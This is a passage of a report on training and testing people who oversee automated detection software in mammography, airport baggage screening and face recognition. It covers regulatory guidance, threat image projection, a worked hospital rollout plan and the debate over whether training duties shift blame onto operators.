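The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, published its 2025 paper on oversight to correct assumptions it considers too optimistic. One is that a system will pass unusual cases to a person. But a mammography program that fails to recognise a rare tumour usually leaves the image unmarked, just as it does with a healthy breast.

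The EDPS also questions the assumption that no decision is automated as long as a person makes the final choice. Its example is police in Durham, England, who used a program to estimate the risk that a suspect would reoffend. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the program. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to treat the system as if it were working alone and to supervise it accordingly. In a hospital, frequent agreement is weak evidence of such reliance, because most mammograms are normal and both the reader and the program will usually get them right. The hospital would have to look at cases in which the program was wrong.

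The paper also argues that telling people about a system's limits is not enough, and that the system itself needs safeguards to keep it within them. For example, a program that works badly with one manufacturer's X-ray machines could reject images from those machines, so that readers would not have to remember the problem.

*Task 5*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives a more detailed list of training content. It recommends teaching staff the basics of machine learning, the software's limits, benefits and risks, error rates and uncertainty, and how to apply a statistical result to a particular person. It also advises trainers not to describe the software as if it were human. The list covers both ways of misusing advice, which it calls decision-automation bias and automation-distrust bias, while many warnings to staff mention only the first.

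This was the guidance as of April 2024. Parliament has since changed the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so employers should check for a newer version before they copy the list. The guidance recommends examples of misjudgements and demonstrations of what the software does well, but its main weakness is that it leaves out practice on the software's mistakes and a test at the end. A trainer could cover every item and still introduce a program with only correct examples, as Dratsch's and Kim's teams did.

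### How employers train operators now

Aviation has the most formal system. Under the EU's detailed aviation security rules, adopted in 2015, people who operate X-ray equipment must pass a standardised image interpretation test before they work alone. They then need at least six hours of classroom or computer-based training every six months, and must renew their certificate at least every three years. That training minimum is about 14 minutes a week, less than the 20 minutes that screeners practised in the study at two European airports. The certificate covers image reading but does not show whether a screener uses a particular detector's alarms well.

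Face comparison has guidance but no comparable licence. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, a body of practitioners, distinguishes between quick checks of a face, as at a border, reviews of candidate lists, and full examinations for a court. It recommends more training for more demanding roles. Trainees learn about facial anatomy and image quality and practise comparing faces feature by feature. The guidance is voluntary, so each agency decides whether to test people and how often they must repeat their training. The Michigan examiner in the Williams case had taken each of her courses only once.

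The College of Policing provides national guidance on live face recognition for police in England and Wales. When the system raises an alert, an officer compares the person with the stored image and decides whether to stop them. Staff receive training for their part in the operation, but each force organises its own training, so an officer's preparation may depend on where they work.

Radiology has many AI curricula but little agreement about them. In 2025 the American College of Radiology, RSNA and two other societies published a shared AI syllabus with separate goals for people who use AI, buy it, advise its developers or build it. This division is sensible because a radiologist who reads scans does not need to know how to train a neural network. Hospitals still have to turn the syllabus into a course.

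Li and colleagues describe one such course, which gave radiology residents three days of lectures, practical sessions and discussions with experts. Its designers assembled a team from several disciplines, asked what residents already knew, set goals, chose teaching methods to fit those goals and evaluated the result. Residents felt more confident afterwards, and 75% said the content applied to their work, but the evaluation did not measure whether they caught more of a program's errors.

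| Programme | Who takes it | Main content | Hours | Test and renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU baggage screening | People who operate X-ray equipment | Recognising prohibited articles | At least 6 in every six months | Image test; new certificate at least every three years |
| Face comparison under the working group's guidance | Analysts and examiners | Facial anatomy, image quality, comparing features | 24 in the FBI's course | Up to the agency |
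| Live face recognition in England and Wales | Police officers and staff in an operation | Checking alerts, deciding whether to stop someone | Up to the force | Up to the force |
| Radiology societies' syllabus | Users, buyers, advisers and developers | AI knowledge for each role | None set | None set |
| Three-day programme described by Li and colleagues | Radiology residents | Lectures, practical sessions, discussion | Three days | Residents rated their own confidence |

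Only the screeners must keep proving that they can do the task.

### Threat image projection

Screeners can also practise while they work. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener sees a single picture and responds as usual. If they report the weapon, the machine displays a message that it was a test, and they check the bag again without the inserted image. If they let the bag pass, the machine displays what they missed. Under EU rules, this can replace the six hours of training if the library has at least 6,000 images and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on such equipment.

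The method gives screeners feedback that real bags almost never provide, and it lets the airport measure how often screeners find the projected articles. For example, a screener who looks at 500 bags per shift, 2% of which contain a projected article, will see 200 of these articles in 20 shifts. If the screener finds 160, their hit rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

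The measurement depends on how realistic the test is. A projected knife may look slightly wrong where it overlaps other objects, and screeners may come to recognise the images in the library. Frequent tests may also make screeners more willing to report a target, as happened in the experiments.

If the machine adds a fake bomb after the detection software has analysed the bag, the software can't flag it, and screeners could learn that an unflagged bomb is always a test. To avoid this, the machine should put alarms on fake bombs about as often as the software flags real ones. The airport could then report each screener's hit rate separately for flagged and unflagged bombs. The rate for unflagged bombs would show whether screeners still search when the software flags nothing.

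Hospitals could copy the idea by adding complete examinations of former patients, with names removed and the outcome known, to the reading list. Inserting a fake tumour into a current patient's scan would be too risky, because a technical fault might leave it in the medical record and a doctor might act on it. The system would have to intercept the report on each test case before it reached anybody. Readers might still recognise a test case by its missing history or an unfamiliar machine, so the hospital would need to prepare a plausible record for each one.

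Choosing the number of test cases is harder in hospitals than in airports. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year will see about 30 cancers. Adding 100 test cancers, 2% of the reading list, would raise the share of images with cancer from 0.6% to about 2.5%, which might lead readers to recall more healthy women. Twenty test cancers a year would distort the work less, but would be too few to reveal much about one reader. If ten readers each had 20, the department would have 200 results, enough to see whether its readers generally overlook unmarked cancers.

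Readers in the British breast screening programme already take regular tests on difficult cases outside their daily work, in a scheme called PERFORMS. Adding software output to such a scheme, including some wrong output, would be simpler than hiding test cases in the reading list. But it would not show how people read when they are busy and don't know they are being tested.

### A hospital introduces mammography software

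The table shows how a hypothetical hospital might prepare its image readers to use a newly bought detection program. The hospital screens 20,000 women a year, of whom 120 have cancer. "Tested" means that an experiment or a comparison of trained and untrained people supports the step, "reasoned" means that it follows from theory or related findings, and "customary" means that professionals recommend or use it though no trial supports it.

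| Step | What the hospital does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Local testing | Runs the program on 10,000 past examinations with known outcomes | Customary |
| 2. Rules for disagreement | Writes down what readers do and record when they disagree with the program, and gives them time for it | Reasoned |
| 3. Unaided practice | Has readers judge images without the program and gives them the answers | Tested with baggage screeners |
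| 4. Lessons on failures | Shows typical misses and false alarms, with practice on both | Tested with road images and in a control-room simulator |
| 5. Supervised cases | Has a senior reader review each person's first 200 examinations with the program | Customary |
| 6. Sign-off | Tests each reader on new cases, including some the program gets wrong | Reasoned |
| 7. Monitoring | Tracks overrides and compares them with later diagnoses | Reasoned |
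| 8. Update | Repeats steps 1, 4 and 6 for whatever has changed | Reasoned |

No trial with mammography readers supports any of the steps marked "tested", so the hospital would be relying on evidence from other tasks.

Brady and colleagues recommend local testing because a program may be less accurate on a hospital's own patients than on those its developers used. A set of 10,000 past examinations should include about 60 cancers. If the program marks 44 of them and also flags 994 of the 9,940 healthy women, its hit rate is 73% and its false alarm rate is 10%. The false alarm rate is accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points, so the hospital would quickly notice if the program flagged far too many images from one of its machines. The hit rate is much less certain and could be anywhere from 61% to 83%. Staff who read the images should also be told that only about one flag in 24 was correct.

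The lessons and the sign-off test each need a different set of cancers that the program missed. With 20 in each set, the hospital would need 40, but the local test supplied only 16. Finding 40 would take the records of about 25,000 women. Hospitals with the same program could share their cases if their machines are similar.

Supervised cases help trainees learn the display and the routine, but hardly prepare them for the program's misses. At 16 missed cancers per 10,000 women, a trainee has about a one-in-four chance of seeing at least one miss in 200 examinations. The senior reader would mostly watch the trainee agree with the program on normal images.

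The sign-off test could contain 120 examinations: 20 cancers the program missed, 20 it marked, 20 false alarms and 60 normal images without a flag. At 30 seconds each, it takes an hour. If the hospital requires readers to find at least 12 of the 20 missed cancers, a reader who finds 70% of such cancers in the long run would fail about one time in nine, and one who finds only half would pass about one time in four. The result is therefore better for deciding who needs more practice than who may keep their job. The test should also limit how many healthy women a reader may recall, because otherwise a reader could pass by recalling everyone.

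Once the program is in use, the hospital can record both dismissed flags and recalls without a flag. A reader with 5,000 examinations a year sees about 500 flags, or 42 a month. If they normally dismiss 85% of them, their monthly dismissal rate will often vary between 75% and 95% by chance. The hospital should therefore look at several months together, and treat a sudden change across all readers as a sign that something has happened to the program or the machines. A high dismissal rate is no reason to reprimand anyone, because dismissing a flag is usually right.

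Then the manufacturer releases an update. The hospital runs the new version on the same 10,000 examinations and finds that it marks 48 of the 60 cancers instead of 44. The new version might mark six cancers that the old one missed, but miss two that the old one marked. Readers who had learned to rely on the program for the type of cancer it now misses need to search for it themselves. The hospital should remove the six from its lessons, add the two, and look for more examples like those two. If the false alarm rate has also risen from 10% to 13%, readers will see almost 600 more false alarms a year and will need more time.

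### Whether training duties shift the blame

Some critics fear that training makes operators easier to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who is blamed for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb responsibility as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In a hospital, for example, managers choose the program, the threshold and the number of scans per hour, then send radiologists on a course about automation bias. If a radiologist later overlooks a tumour that the program did not mark, the managers can use the attendance list to show that they had warned them.

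Some evidence supports this objection. Experienced British readers missed many more of the unmarked cancers when they worked with software. When most competent people make the same mistake under the same conditions, the conditions are probably a better explanation than one person's carelessness. The ICO also warns that fear of blame can push people to follow a system against their own judgement, and the chest X-ray experiment found tentative evidence of this.

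The AI Act places the training duties on organisations, and Article 26 requires them to give operators authority and support as well as training. A hospital that trains its readers but leaves them no time to check a flag would struggle to argue that it had supported them. The EDPS says that putting a person into the process should not be a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Brady and colleagues note that when care falls short, liability may extend to the developer and the hospital as well as the clinician.

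Dropping the duty to train would not protect operators. The Detroit detective had received no training in face recognition, and Williams's lawyers used this against the city. A training duty gives an injured person, or the operator, a standard to hold the employer to. But IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if a system causes harm, how closely the operator followed the instructions will matter. Instructions to examine every image thoroughly, in a department that allows readers 20 seconds for each, would protect the employer more than the patient.

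The objection is therefore stronger against Article 4 than against Article 26, because an employer can satisfy Article 4 with a course that changes nothing. Much depends on how an organisation investigates mistakes. After a missed cancer, a hospital could give the same mammogram and software output to ten other readers, mixed in with ordinary cases. If seven of them also miss the cancer, the hospital should look at the program, the threshold and the workload before it disciplines anyone.
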